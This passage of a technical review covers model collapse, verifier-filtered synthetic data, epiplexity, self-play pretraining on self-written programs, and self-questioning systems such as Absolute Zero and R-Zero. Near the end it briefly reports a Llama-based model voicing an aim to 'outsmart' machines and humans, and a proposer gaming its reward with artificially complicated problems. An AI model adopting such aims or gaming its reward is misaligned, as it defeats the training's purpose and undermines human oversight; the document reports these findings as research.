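Collapse also depends on whether the original text is kept. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues added fresh human text at every stage but had the newest model rewrite everything from earlier stages. Collapse appeared reliably by the sixth stage, when about a sixth of the data was still human. This is a harsher test than adding new data to old, because it destroys the originals. AI companies can avoid that loss by keeping the copies of the web they already have.

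Keeping the original data generally seems to prevent the runaway decline that Shumailov and colleagues described. It's less clear that doing so protects rare cases. Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose some of them, but don't know how many or how quickly.

### What a verifier adds

Developers routinely throw away bad samples, but most of these experiments leave out that step. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues studied a loop that generates data, filters them with a verifier, and retrains on what remains. The verifier has an imperfect estimate of the right answer and rejects samples that are too far from it.

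Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and the model's first estimate is 13. The verifier rejects more of the high samples than the low ones, so the retrained model moves towards 10.5. Its error falls from 3 to 0.5 and then stays there. If the model's first estimate is 9 instead, it passes 10 on its way to 10.5, so its error falls from 1 to almost nothing and then rises to 0.5.

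Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. As long as the number of accepted samples keeps growing, repeated retraining makes the model converge to the centre of the verifier's knowledge, which matches the true parameters only if the verifier is unbiased. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the endpoint.

They then tested the idea on handwritten digits. An image generator began with only 500 real images, while the verifier, a separate network, was trained on all 60,000 real images to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round the researchers kept the 10% of generated images that the verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds the generator's best score on a measure of distance from real images was 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer images,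 the generator stopped improving early or got worse, and without a verifier its images became much worse.

The gains were large, but the generator was probably recovering information from the 59,500 images that only the verifier had seen. The same applies to their experiment with a small language model that summarised news articles. The verifier compared each summary with a human-written one, and the researchers kept the best eighth. Scores improved at first and then levelled off. Neither loop was strictly closed, because both verifiers had human data that the model lacked.

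An exact verifier, by contrast, has no bias for the model to inherit. The rules of Go are such a verifier, which is why AlphaGo Zero kept getting stronger even though it constantly discarded its older games. But even an exact verifier can check only the data the model generates. KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups looks much like the result of a rare case disappearing from the training data, or hardly ever appearing there.

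*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, October 2026) examines what happens when the verifier is perfect. In their setup, a model learns a linear formula from real examples and then generates answers with some random variation. The verifier accepts every answer within a certain distance of the truth. Sheen and Zhou found that a stricter verifier isn't always better, and that some randomness helps.

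Retraining on verified answers is more useful when the model's answers vary a lot, because some will be close to the truth even where its usual answer is wrong. If the answers hardly vary, the verifier accepts mainly the cases that the model already gets right, and the model learns little from them. When the variation is large compared with the verifier's tolerance, halving the tolerance can cut the squared error left over from the original model by a factor of about 16. Repeating this retraining shrinks that error geometrically.

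However, a very strict verifier accepts few samples. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, a common way to save computing power, making the verifier stricter first lowers the error and then raises it. A training loop that generates its own problems can also run short of useful samples if it drifts towards trivial problems.

### Synthetic data in ordinary pretraining

Developers already pretrain models on a lot of machine-written text, usually produced by having a model rewrite existing documents. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, lists recent models from MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA among those that rely on some form of this.

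The broadest public test of how much synthetic text helps comes from Meta. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with pages that a language model had rephrased, either in clear prose or as questions and answers, and with new "textbook" chapters that the model wrote from topics found on the web. They measured the loss on human text from many fields.

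| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| All rephrased | No faster |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| All textbooks | Much worse |

The best share of rephrased text was about 30%. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training data. Larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well, so the results may not apply to the biggest systems.

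The speed-up of 5 to 10 times may exaggerate what developers would gain, because the web pages in the comparison were unfiltered. Part of the benefit may come from tidying up text that a careful developer would have cleaned or removed anyway. The experiments also cover only one round of generation. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse in that round with rephrased text, but the results for textbooks resembled what theories of collapse predict. That difference makes sense because a rephrased page is still based on something a person wrote, while a textbook chapter written from a few keywords depends much more on what the generator tends to produce.

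*It's All Training* goes further and uses no ordinary web text. PleIAs started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens in the parts it used, and had language models turn them into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. Simply asking one large model for questions produced a narrow range of phrasings, so the researchers set six features of each question at random, including its difficulty, its style and the kind of person asking.

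They trained a model with about 600 million parameters on this text and two otherwise identical models, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents. The first model beat the others by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones, even after the others had extra training in answering questions. It did poorly on tests that require broad knowledge of the web, as one would expect from so few articles.

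So a small amount of human text can be surprisingly useful when models rewrite it. Rewriting may help because it puts knowledge into a form that a learner with limited computing power can use more easily, which is the idea behind a measure called epiplexity. But the rewriting models had been trained far more than the models that learned from their output, and one stage used answers from a leading commercial-scale model. The result is better evidence that a strong model can teach a weak one efficiently than that a model can teach itself.

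### Has collapse happened in deployed models?

Nobody seems to have documented a deployed model that collapsed because its training data contained too much AI-generated material. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) cites examples from regression, text generation and image synthesis, but these are research experiments. OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen faster since early 2026, which is evidence against collapse.

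Developers have probably avoided model collapse by keeping their old data, filtering the new, and continuing to add material from people. Their models have still been exposed to AI-generated data. In early 2024, ChatGPT alone was producing about a thousandth as many words each day as all of humanity, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Researchers have also found generated images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators.

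Rare cases could disappear even while the average loss falls. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that collapse in language would probably be hard to detect, and cites a study in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. The similarity could be an early sign of collapse, but the models may also be alike because they learned from much of the same text.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters that was trained repeatedly on a growing collection of synthetic data. The model got better at the kinds of mathematics problem it was already good at and worse at the kinds it did poorly on, a decline that an average score can hide.

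There is much clearer evidence that released models lose variety during the training that follows pretraining. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares models straight after pretraining with the finished versions that companies trained to follow instructions. Asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time", the finished models wrote much less varied ones, and in most comparisons larger finished models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. Each pair shared the same pretraining data, so the loss must come from the later training, and it takes only one generation of models.

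## Pretraining on programs a model writes itself, and whether computation creates information

A model that trains on its own output can lose information, which is the problem called model collapse. An older objection is that such training can never add information, because a computer can only rearrange what someone put into it. If so, the model can at best stay as good as it already is.

### The objection

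One version of the objection rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose *W* is a fact about the world, *X* is some data about it, and *Y* is anything computed from *X* alone. Then

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

where *I*, the mutual information, is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1. A language model could turn the report into a thousand articles, and someone who read them all would still have at most 0.53 bits of information about the toss. If the model also misstates the report 10% of the time, a single article is right only 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits.

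Another version uses Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*(*x*), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, apply this measure to artificial evolution. To reproduce a deterministic system's state after *t* steps, all anyone needs is its rule *S*, its starting state *M*₀ and the number *t*. Therefore

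*K*(state after *t* steps) ≤ *K*(*S*) + *K*(*M*₀) + *K*(*t*) + a constant

Writing down the number of steps *t* takes about log₂ *t* bits, so running a program for a billion steps adds only about 30 bits to the complexity of its state. Doubling the running time adds about one more bit.

Because log *t* keeps growing, this isn't strictly a ceiling, but a program that only counts upwards achieves the same growth. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues point out that a program that prints every possible string in order would pass a simple test of open-endedness based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is partly why they propose a stricter one.

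### What the objection implies for AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a short training program, and ended with a network of tens of millions of parameters. Training used random numbers, but a computer can generate suitable ones from a short seed. A complete description of the finished network therefore needs only the program, the seed, and about 25 bits to specify stopping after 44 million games. Measured by the length of its shortest description, a network that beats Stockfish contains hardly any more information than the untrained program did.

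Shannon entropy, which underlies the data processing inequality, measures only uncertainty about random outcomes. Fixing the seed makes training deterministic, so the finished network has an entropy of zero.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept the mathematics but argue that it measures the wrong thing, because both results assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect chess play from the rules alone, using a short program that searches every possible continuation. No real computer could finish that search. AlphaZero's parameters store the results of a huge amount of computation, so a player can use them to choose a good move without repeating that computation.

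Multiplying two large prime numbers gives a simpler example. The product determines the primes, so someone who knows the product gains no information, in Shannon's sense, from being told the primes. But computing the primes from the product might take longer than the age of the universe, so being told them would be very useful.

### Separating structure from randomness

Computation can also create apparent randomness. A pseudorandom generator uses a fixed procedure to stretch a short seed, such as one of 256 bits, into a million bits. The output's entropy is at most 256 bits. But if the generator is secure, no reasonably fast program can distinguish its output from coin tosses, so an observer who doesn't know the seed faces nearly a million bits of unpredictability. Finzi and colleagues prove a general form of this result, assuming that secure generators exist, as cryptographers widely believe.

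A million unpredictable bits are useless for training, however, because a model can't learn anything from them. A useful measure must therefore separate what a limited learner can learn from what will always look random to it. To define one, Finzi and colleagues consider every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset *X* within a time limit *T*. They choose the program *P*\* that minimises

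|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of the program's predictions. Apart from the base of the logarithm, it is the loss that language models are trained to reduce, added up over the whole dataset. The two parts of the minimum get separate names:

- Epiplexity, *S*_T(*X*) = |*P*\*|: the structure that the learner can extract.
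- Time-bounded entropy, *H*_T(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)]: what remains unpredictable to it.

A program that treats a coin as fair needs a million bits to record a million tosses. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, adding a few bits to the program to specify that probability cuts the record to about 469,000 bits. Any further addition would take up at least as many bits as it saved, so the dataset has very low epiplexity and high time-bounded entropy. The best program for English text is far longer, because rules of spelling and grammar save many more bits than they take to write down.

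Nobody can search through every program, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. The area is small if the loss drops to that level almost immediately, because there was little to learn, or if it never drops, because the network could learn nothing. It is large if the loss declines slowly over a long time, because the network kept learning structure. Finzi and colleagues warn that this estimate relies on a heuristic argument. Their more rigorous method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long and gives smaller numbers, but it ranked datasets in much the same order.

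### Three rules, three kinds of data

Elementary cellular automata are about the simplest systems that show the difference. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives the new value for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits describe it completely, and there are 256 possible rules.

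Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to look at a row of 64 cells and predict what it would be 48 steps later. They compared three rules:

| Rule | A cell's new value | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's value | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | The left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Does not fall | High | Low |
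| 54 | The cell's own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Falls slowly and keeps falling | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each step shifts the row by one place and flips every value. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the answer is the original row moved 48 places. Rule 30 mixes the cells so thoroughly that the network cannot do better than guessing. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. A network can learn to recognise these patterns and predict their collisions, even if it can't predict every cell.

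All three datasets come from eight-bit rules run for the same number of steps, so the amount of computation doesn't determine how much a learner can get out of the data. A system that generates its own training data needs a way to find processes like rule 54 among a great many like rules 15 and 30.

The amount of structure in the data also depends on how much computing power the learner has. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks wrote out 15 intermediate rows before answering. With little computing power, they did worse than networks that answered directly. Above a certain level, they suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped. They had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly and no longer needed a catalogue of patterns. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data, where the equivalent shortcut might be simulating the world from the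 laws of physics.

The same idea applies to mathematics. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a researcher's explanation of the concept, gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean would accept. A short program can list them by trying every possible string and keeping the ones that pass. A learner with unlimited time would need only that program, but one with limited time does better to store ideas that keep recurring in proofs, which takes a much longer program.

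An older measure called sophistication also separates structure from randomness, but without limiting computing power. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette showed that the output of a short program almost always has low sophistication, and noted that their argument fails once computing power is limited. They also simulated cream mixing into coffee by swapping neighbouring particles on a grid. They estimated the structure in the cup by blurring each picture and measuring its size after compression with a standard program. The compressed size rose as the liquids began to mix, then fell as the cup became uniform. So a process that creates structure may destroy it if it keeps running.

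### What epiplexity does not promise

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, regardless of what the structure is about, so a network that has learned everything about the patterns in rule 54 may be no better at diagnosing an illness.

Finzi and colleagues tested the link between epiplexity and usefulness on records of chess games. They trained some networks on the moves followed by the final board, and others on the final board followed by the moves. Reconstructing the moves from the board is harder, and the board-first order had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the networks that had seen the board first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues say that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any specific task.

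The theory also proves less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the epiplexity of some datasets grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. They call this a "very modest" amount of structure, far below what natural data seem to contain. They think a short, fast program can probably produce data whose epiplexity far exceeds the program's length, but they haven't proved it. The best evidence is experimental, from systems such as rule 54 and AlphaZero.

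### Learning from random programs

If computation can create structure, a model might learn something useful about text and images before seeing any. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tested this idea by passing random characters through neural networks with random parameters, then training a transformer to predict the output. The output contained no more information than the original characters, but it had patterns, such as certain characters that kept recurring.

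Bloem explains the idea by comparing a monkey typing at random on a typewriter with one typing at random on a computer. The monkey at the computer should produce the works of Shakespeare sooner, because it only has to type a program that prints them, and that program can be shorter than the works. Data from random programs will therefore contain regularities that random characters lack, and some of these may also occur in real-world data.

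The trained model predicted all six test datasets better than chance without having trained on any of them, and larger models did better. Training it further on real data was also faster than starting from scratch. But the method does not adjust the programs to what the model has already learned.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) added that adjustment. Its system has two transformers, both starting with random parameters. The generator (the proposer) writes programs, and the learner (the solver) tries to predict what they print.

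The programs use a language with eight basic instructions. These move along a tape of numbers, change the number at the current position, repeat a block of instructions, read a random byte (a number from 0 to 255), or print a byte. The researchers added ten shortcuts for common combinations of these instructions. With unlimited time and memory, the language could express any computation. Every string of instructions runs without an error, and a time limit ensures every program stops.

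Each round of training has these steps:

1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds slightly altered copies of programs that earned high rewards, and some older programs chosen at random.
2. The computer runs them all.
3. The learner takes one training step to predict the output better, one byte at a time.
4. The generator takes a training step that makes programs with high rewards more likely.

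The next byte of a program's output is always the right answer, so nobody has to check the learner's predictions. The difficulty is deciding which programs are worth learning from.

### Rewarding what the learner can build on

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict. But a program can easily print endless random bytes, and nothing is harder to predict. A generator rewarded this way could settle on such programs, and the learner would learn nothing from them. A television showing noise fails the test of open-endedness for a similar reason.

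The reward they chose compares what a program would teach the learner with what the learner has been learning recently. Let *θ* be the learner's parameters in the current round *e*, and *θ*_past its parameters halfway back to the start, in round *e*/2. The reward for a program with output *y* is

*r* = |⟨∇*L*(*y*; *θ*), *P* ⊙ (*θ*_past − *θ*)⟩|

The gradient ∇*L* describes how the learner's loss on this output would respond to a small change in each parameter. *P* rescales the parameters to match the step sizes used in training. The brackets denote multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The reward is therefore large if moving the parameters in the direction they have recently moved strongly affects how well the learner predicts this output.

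Suppose the learner has only two parameters, which have recently changed by 3 and 1, and ignore *P*. These programs would push the parameters as follows:

| Program's output | Change that would improve prediction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extends a pattern the learner is picking up | (2, 1) | 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 |
| Already mastered | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Random bytes | (−1, 3) | −1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 0 |

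Random bytes can produce a large gradient, but its direction is arbitrary, and in a network with millions of parameters such a direction will rarely line up with recent progress.

This reward plays the same role as regret in PAIRED, which designs mazes for its learners. PAIRED needs a second learner to show that a task is possible, whereas here the evidence comes from the learner's own history. One drawback is that a valuable kind of structure would also earn little at first if it were unrelated to anything the learner had already learned.

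Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several on small models. They then tested what happened when they changed the reward, using models with one million parameters. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better and a uniform guess scores 8:

| Reward | Web text | Photographs | Melodies | 8-bit audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
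| Shuffled among the programs in each round | 5.96 | 7.14 | 3.26 | 2.91 |
| None: random programs and no generator | 7.75 | 7.83 | 7.09 | 3.93 |
| Reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 | 11.00 | 7.67 |

The reward clearly helps, and reversing it makes the learner worse than a uniform guess on everything in the table except audio. But when the rewards are shuffled, so they no longer indicate which programs were good, the system still achieves between 37% and 78% of the improvement over random programs. Much of the improvement must therefore come from another part of the method, perhaps the reuse of old programs.

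### What the learner could predict

In the main experiment, Cowsik and colleagues trained models with up to about 25 million parameters on as many as 34 billion one-byte tokens of program output. They then tested the models, without further training, on web text, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA, computer code and formal mathematics.

The loss fell steadily on all of these as the researchers used more computing power, *C*. They fitted the results with a power law that approaches a floor:

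*L*(*C*) = *E* + *AC*^(−*α*)

Here *E* is the floor. Cowsik and colleagues compared their exponents with published ones for models trained directly on each kind of data. The table converts both into the share of the loss above the floor that a tenfold increase in computing removes:

| Data | Removed by tenfold computing, self-play | Removed by tenfold computing, direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 25% | 10–20% |
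| Photographs | 28% | 14–21% |
| 8-bit audio | 45% | 24–28% |
| Formal mathematics | 26% | 32% |
| C source code | 23% | 32% |

The percentages apply to the loss above each curve's own floor, and the floor for self-play is probably much higher. They therefore don't show that self-play is a better way to learn English than reading English, since a model can quickly approach a poor result. The exponents are also imprecise. When the researchers stored the same photographs with the colour values in a different order, the share of that loss removed was 14% instead of 28%.

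Learners trained on random programs from the same language improved much more slowly. So the system had to find the useful programs, because having every possible program available was not enough. By round 512, generators had found programs that print arithmetic, geometric, quadratic, cubic and Fibonacci-like sequences. A sample of 164 million random programs contained 1,526 that print arithmetic sequences and none that print the others.

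A more demanding comparison used text from random grammars, artificial data designed to have nested structure like that of language. Learners trained on it did better on text and code than learners trained by self-play, but worse on images, music, audio and speech. If people know what kind of data a model will be used on, designing suitable artificial data may therefore be more efficient than searching for it.

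The generator also kept improving. Cowsik and colleagues trained new learners on collections with the same number of programs, drawn from successively longer stretches of the generator's training. The later collections had higher epiplexity, and learners trained on them predicted text, audio and images better. This makes it less likely that the main learner improved only because it practiced more on the same material.

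The learner could also pick up simple tasks from examples, without any change to its parameters. Given enough examples, it almost always correctly reversed a string or looked up an entry in a list of pairs. When adding two numbers, it first guessed the most common bytes, then after a few examples copied earlier ones. After about four examples it began to get the lower half of the binary digits right, and by the eighth it was getting the upper half right as well. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability.

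The experiment did use some natural data. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate based on the loss on web text and DNA, because success on self-generated programs doesn't show which settings help with real data. No model trained on those datasets, and a few settings can carry very little information about them. But the results on images, melodies and audio are cleaner evidence of transfer, because the researchers didn't use that data for tuning.

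### Universal structure and contingent information

To explain why printing number sequences would help a model predict photographs, Cowsik and colleagues distinguish two things that a model learns from natural data. Universal structure consists of regularities that appear in data from many sources, such as repetition, nesting, and the tendency of whatever has been common so far to stay common. Contingent information consists of facts about one particular world, such as Australia's capital or the spelling of "chocolate".

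They add this distinction to a standard formula for a model's loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*_c^*β* + *C*/*D*_u^*γ*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D*_c is the amount of contingent information available to the model, and *D*_u is the amount of universal structure. *A*, *B* and *C* are constants, and *E* is the loss that even an ideal model would have.

Ordinary training data supplies both kinds. Self-play increases *D*_u but leaves *D*_c fixed, so the third term never shrinks. It becomes part of a higher floor:

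*E*′ = *E* + *B*/*D*_c^*β*

If self-play produces universal structure at a rate that follows a power law, the loss will also follow a power law, but towards *E*′ instead of *E*. The curves in the experiment have this shape. Self-play might teach a model that a word it has just seen is likely to appear again, but no amount of self-play will teach it to predict "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is".

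The data processing inequality still applies to facts like these. No amount of computation can recover a *W* such as the capital of Australia from unrelated data. The objection doesn't apply to universal structure, because that consists of things a learner with enough time could have worked out for itself, rather than facts about a particular source.

There is one possible way around the higher floor. Cowsik and colleagues note that a model able to read an unlimited amount of text at once could in theory learn any subject from that text, without further training. The facts would still come from outside, but the model would get them during use instead of during training.

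This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly indirect. The formula can't be exact, because it gives an infinite loss when *D*_c is zero, as it is supposed to be in this experiment. The exponents for self-play and direct training are similar, so the researchers cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. This similarity is only weak support, because exponents can double when someone rearranges the same photographs.

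The floor matters more than the exponent for whether improvement can continue indefinitely. Gains from this kind of self-play on any particular collection of human text should eventually level off, even if the generator never runs out of new structure. The learner might keep getting better at the self-play task of predicting programs without getting better at predicting that text.

### What larger models might change

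The experiments used models about a fifth the size of OPT-125M, the small language model in the best-known model collapse experiment, and none could read more than 4,096 bytes at a time. Cowsik and colleagues think the most immediate open question is whether the results hold for larger models. They suggest that larger systems may need a richer programming language, one that lets the generator build new programs from pieces that have already proved useful. In the present language, it has to write each program almost from scratch.

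It's also unclear how much self-play adds once a model has plenty of natural data. The researchers trained two networks with 24.4 million parameters on real data, one that had finished self-play and an identical one that started with random parameters. The self-play network needed 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million, and 421 million tokens of images instead of 588 million. But the gap in loss had narrowed considerably by the end, so self-play mainly made learning faster.

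That saving looks small beside the billions of tokens of self-play that came before it. But many later models can start from the same learner, so the self-play needs to be done only once, and using computation to save data makes more sense when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful. Still, a benefit that fades as natural data accumulates might be negligible for a model already trained on most of the web.

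Developers already have models trained on natural data, so it would be more useful to them to test the reverse order, training such a model further on programs it writes itself. Cowsik and colleagues suggest this but did not try it. The model may already know most of the simple universal structure, in which case the generator would have to find much deeper regularities to help. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that language models in self-play stall for this reason, as the loop stops supplying more information that a limited learner can absorb.

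## Absolute Zero and R-Zero: language models that set their own problems

Most self-play for language models starts from a model that has already learned from human text. One early method, SPIN, trained a model to improve on its own previous version, using a fixed set of human-written answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that this training provably converges to the distribution of its data, so the human answers limit how good the model can get. Since 2025, several systems have tried to avoid that limit by having the model write the problems as well.

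A model that writes its own problems needs a source of correct answers. Absolute Zero gets them from a Python interpreter, and R-Zero from a vote among the model's own answers.

### How Absolute Zero makes and checks its tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one language model as both proposer and solver. Every task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the first item, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 3]. This gives three kinds of task:

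- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, find the output, [1, 3].
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that works. Here [3, 1, 5] would be as good as the original.
- **Induction:** given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. It must also give the right outputs for examples that the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input. The system discards programs that crash, use forbidden modules, or give different outputs on two runs. Python's output becomes the correct answer, so the model can set a problem without knowing how to solve it. The system stores valid tasks and shows the proposer six of them each time, with an instruction to write something different. It started with only one program, which returned its input unchanged.

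To judge the difficulty of a task, the solver attempts it eight times. If *r̄* is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

*r* = 1 − *r̄* if 0 < *r̄* < 1, and 0 otherwise

A task solved once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, and one solved four times earns 0.5. A task solved in all eight attempts or in none earns nothing, so a very hard task will usually earn nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is about 0.07 for a task the solver has a 1% chance of solving, and it reaches its maximum of 0.65 when the chance is about 26%.

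### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The table compares models with 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family:

| Model | Human-selected training problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder version, before self-play | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder version, Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
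| General version, before self-play | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General version, Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General version, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Absolute Zero's average of 50.4 beat every earlier model of its size in the comparison, including Open-Reasoner-Zero. Part of that lead came from starting with a model already specialized for code. When both methods started from the general version, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 1.8 points higher.

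The improvement in mathematics is more surprising, because the model practised only on code. Two models that started from the same coder version and trained on 22,000 human-selected coding examples gained 3.6 and 4.6 points in mathematics, while Absolute Zero gained 15.2. Perhaps working out what a program does, step by step, is closer to solving a mathematics problem than writing code is.

Larger models gained more. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a coder model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tests resembling the self-made tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

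Most of the gain remained when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver of the general version, with an average of 45.4 instead of 46.8. Hiding the earlier tasks from the proposer lowered the average more, to 43.8, possibly because the new tasks became less varied. Filling the store with human-written LeetCode problems raised coding scores at first, but they levelled off at about the same value as without those problems, and mathematics scores were lower.

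Not every attempt to make the tasks harder worked. In a side experiment, the proposer had to write new programs that called earlier ones. Often the new program just returned the earlier one's result, which added no difficulty.

A version based on Meta's Llama model sometimes produced alarming reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason to keep overseeing such systems, even if people no longer need to write the tasks.

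### R-Zero: a vote instead of an interpreter

Many questions can't be turned into a program to run, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels, the answers that training treats as correct, from the model itself. It starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label.

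Suppose five of the ten answers are 12, three are 15 and two are 20. The label is 12, and the share that agrees with it is *p* = 0.5. The Challenger's reward is

*r* = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|

minus a penalty if many questions in the same batch have similar wording. This example earns the full reward of 1, while a question on which all ten answers agree earns 0. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven answers match the label. If the true answer to the example is 15, training makes a wrong answer more likely.

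R-Zero rewards the Challenger most for questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and a majority vote among those answers is often least reliable on these questions. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because Python computes a reliable answer even when the task is hard.

R-Zero still worked well for a while. After three rounds, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had improved its average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9, and its score on general reasoning tests from 26.3 to 31.2. Training the same model on human-labelled problems raised the mathematics average only slightly higher, to about 50.6. With an untrained Challenger the average was 45.0, so about a third of the improvement in mathematics did not depend on training the Challenger.

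### Why R-Zero gets worse again

Huang and colleagues then ran the loop for more rounds, and performance eventually declined for models of every size. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model and for a variant in which a single model played both roles. The researchers used Google's Gemini to check whether the labels were correct.

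| Round | Mathematics, two models | Correct labels | Mathematics, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

A separate check of 200 questions per round, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, found that the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% to 63% over the first three rounds. The percentages differ between judges, but all show a decline. Labels became less accurate partly because the questions became harder. The first-round Solver answered 59% of first-round questions correctly but only 47% of third-round questions.

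Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause of the decline. The smallest model peaked when 71% of its labels were correct, and the 4-billion-parameter model when only 49% were. If errors alone caused the decline, the models would probably have peaked at more similar levels of label accuracy. The researchers suggest that the self-generated data may also lose variety, as in model collapse.

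*R-Diverse* (2026) describes two ways that could happen despite the penalty for repetition. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to old questions in later rounds. It also compares their wording, so it misses questions that look different but require the same reasoning. For example, a question about trains and one about filling a bath can both be solved with the same pair of equations.

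How the loop filters its training data may matter even more than how it rewards the two roles. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and filters on Python tasks and on tasks in a small artificial language. The artificial language rules out some quirks of Python as the cause of the results. Removing the filter on training data led to irreversible collapse, whatever the rewards. When the solver's reward came from the model itself, giving only the proposer access to the correct answers sped up the collapse. A reliable proposer apparently helps little if the solver can reward itself for mistakes.

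Even an exact checker doesn't guarantee useful problems. In formal mathematics, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that over long runs the proposer learned to game its reward with artificially complicated problems.

### Measuring what the solver can learn

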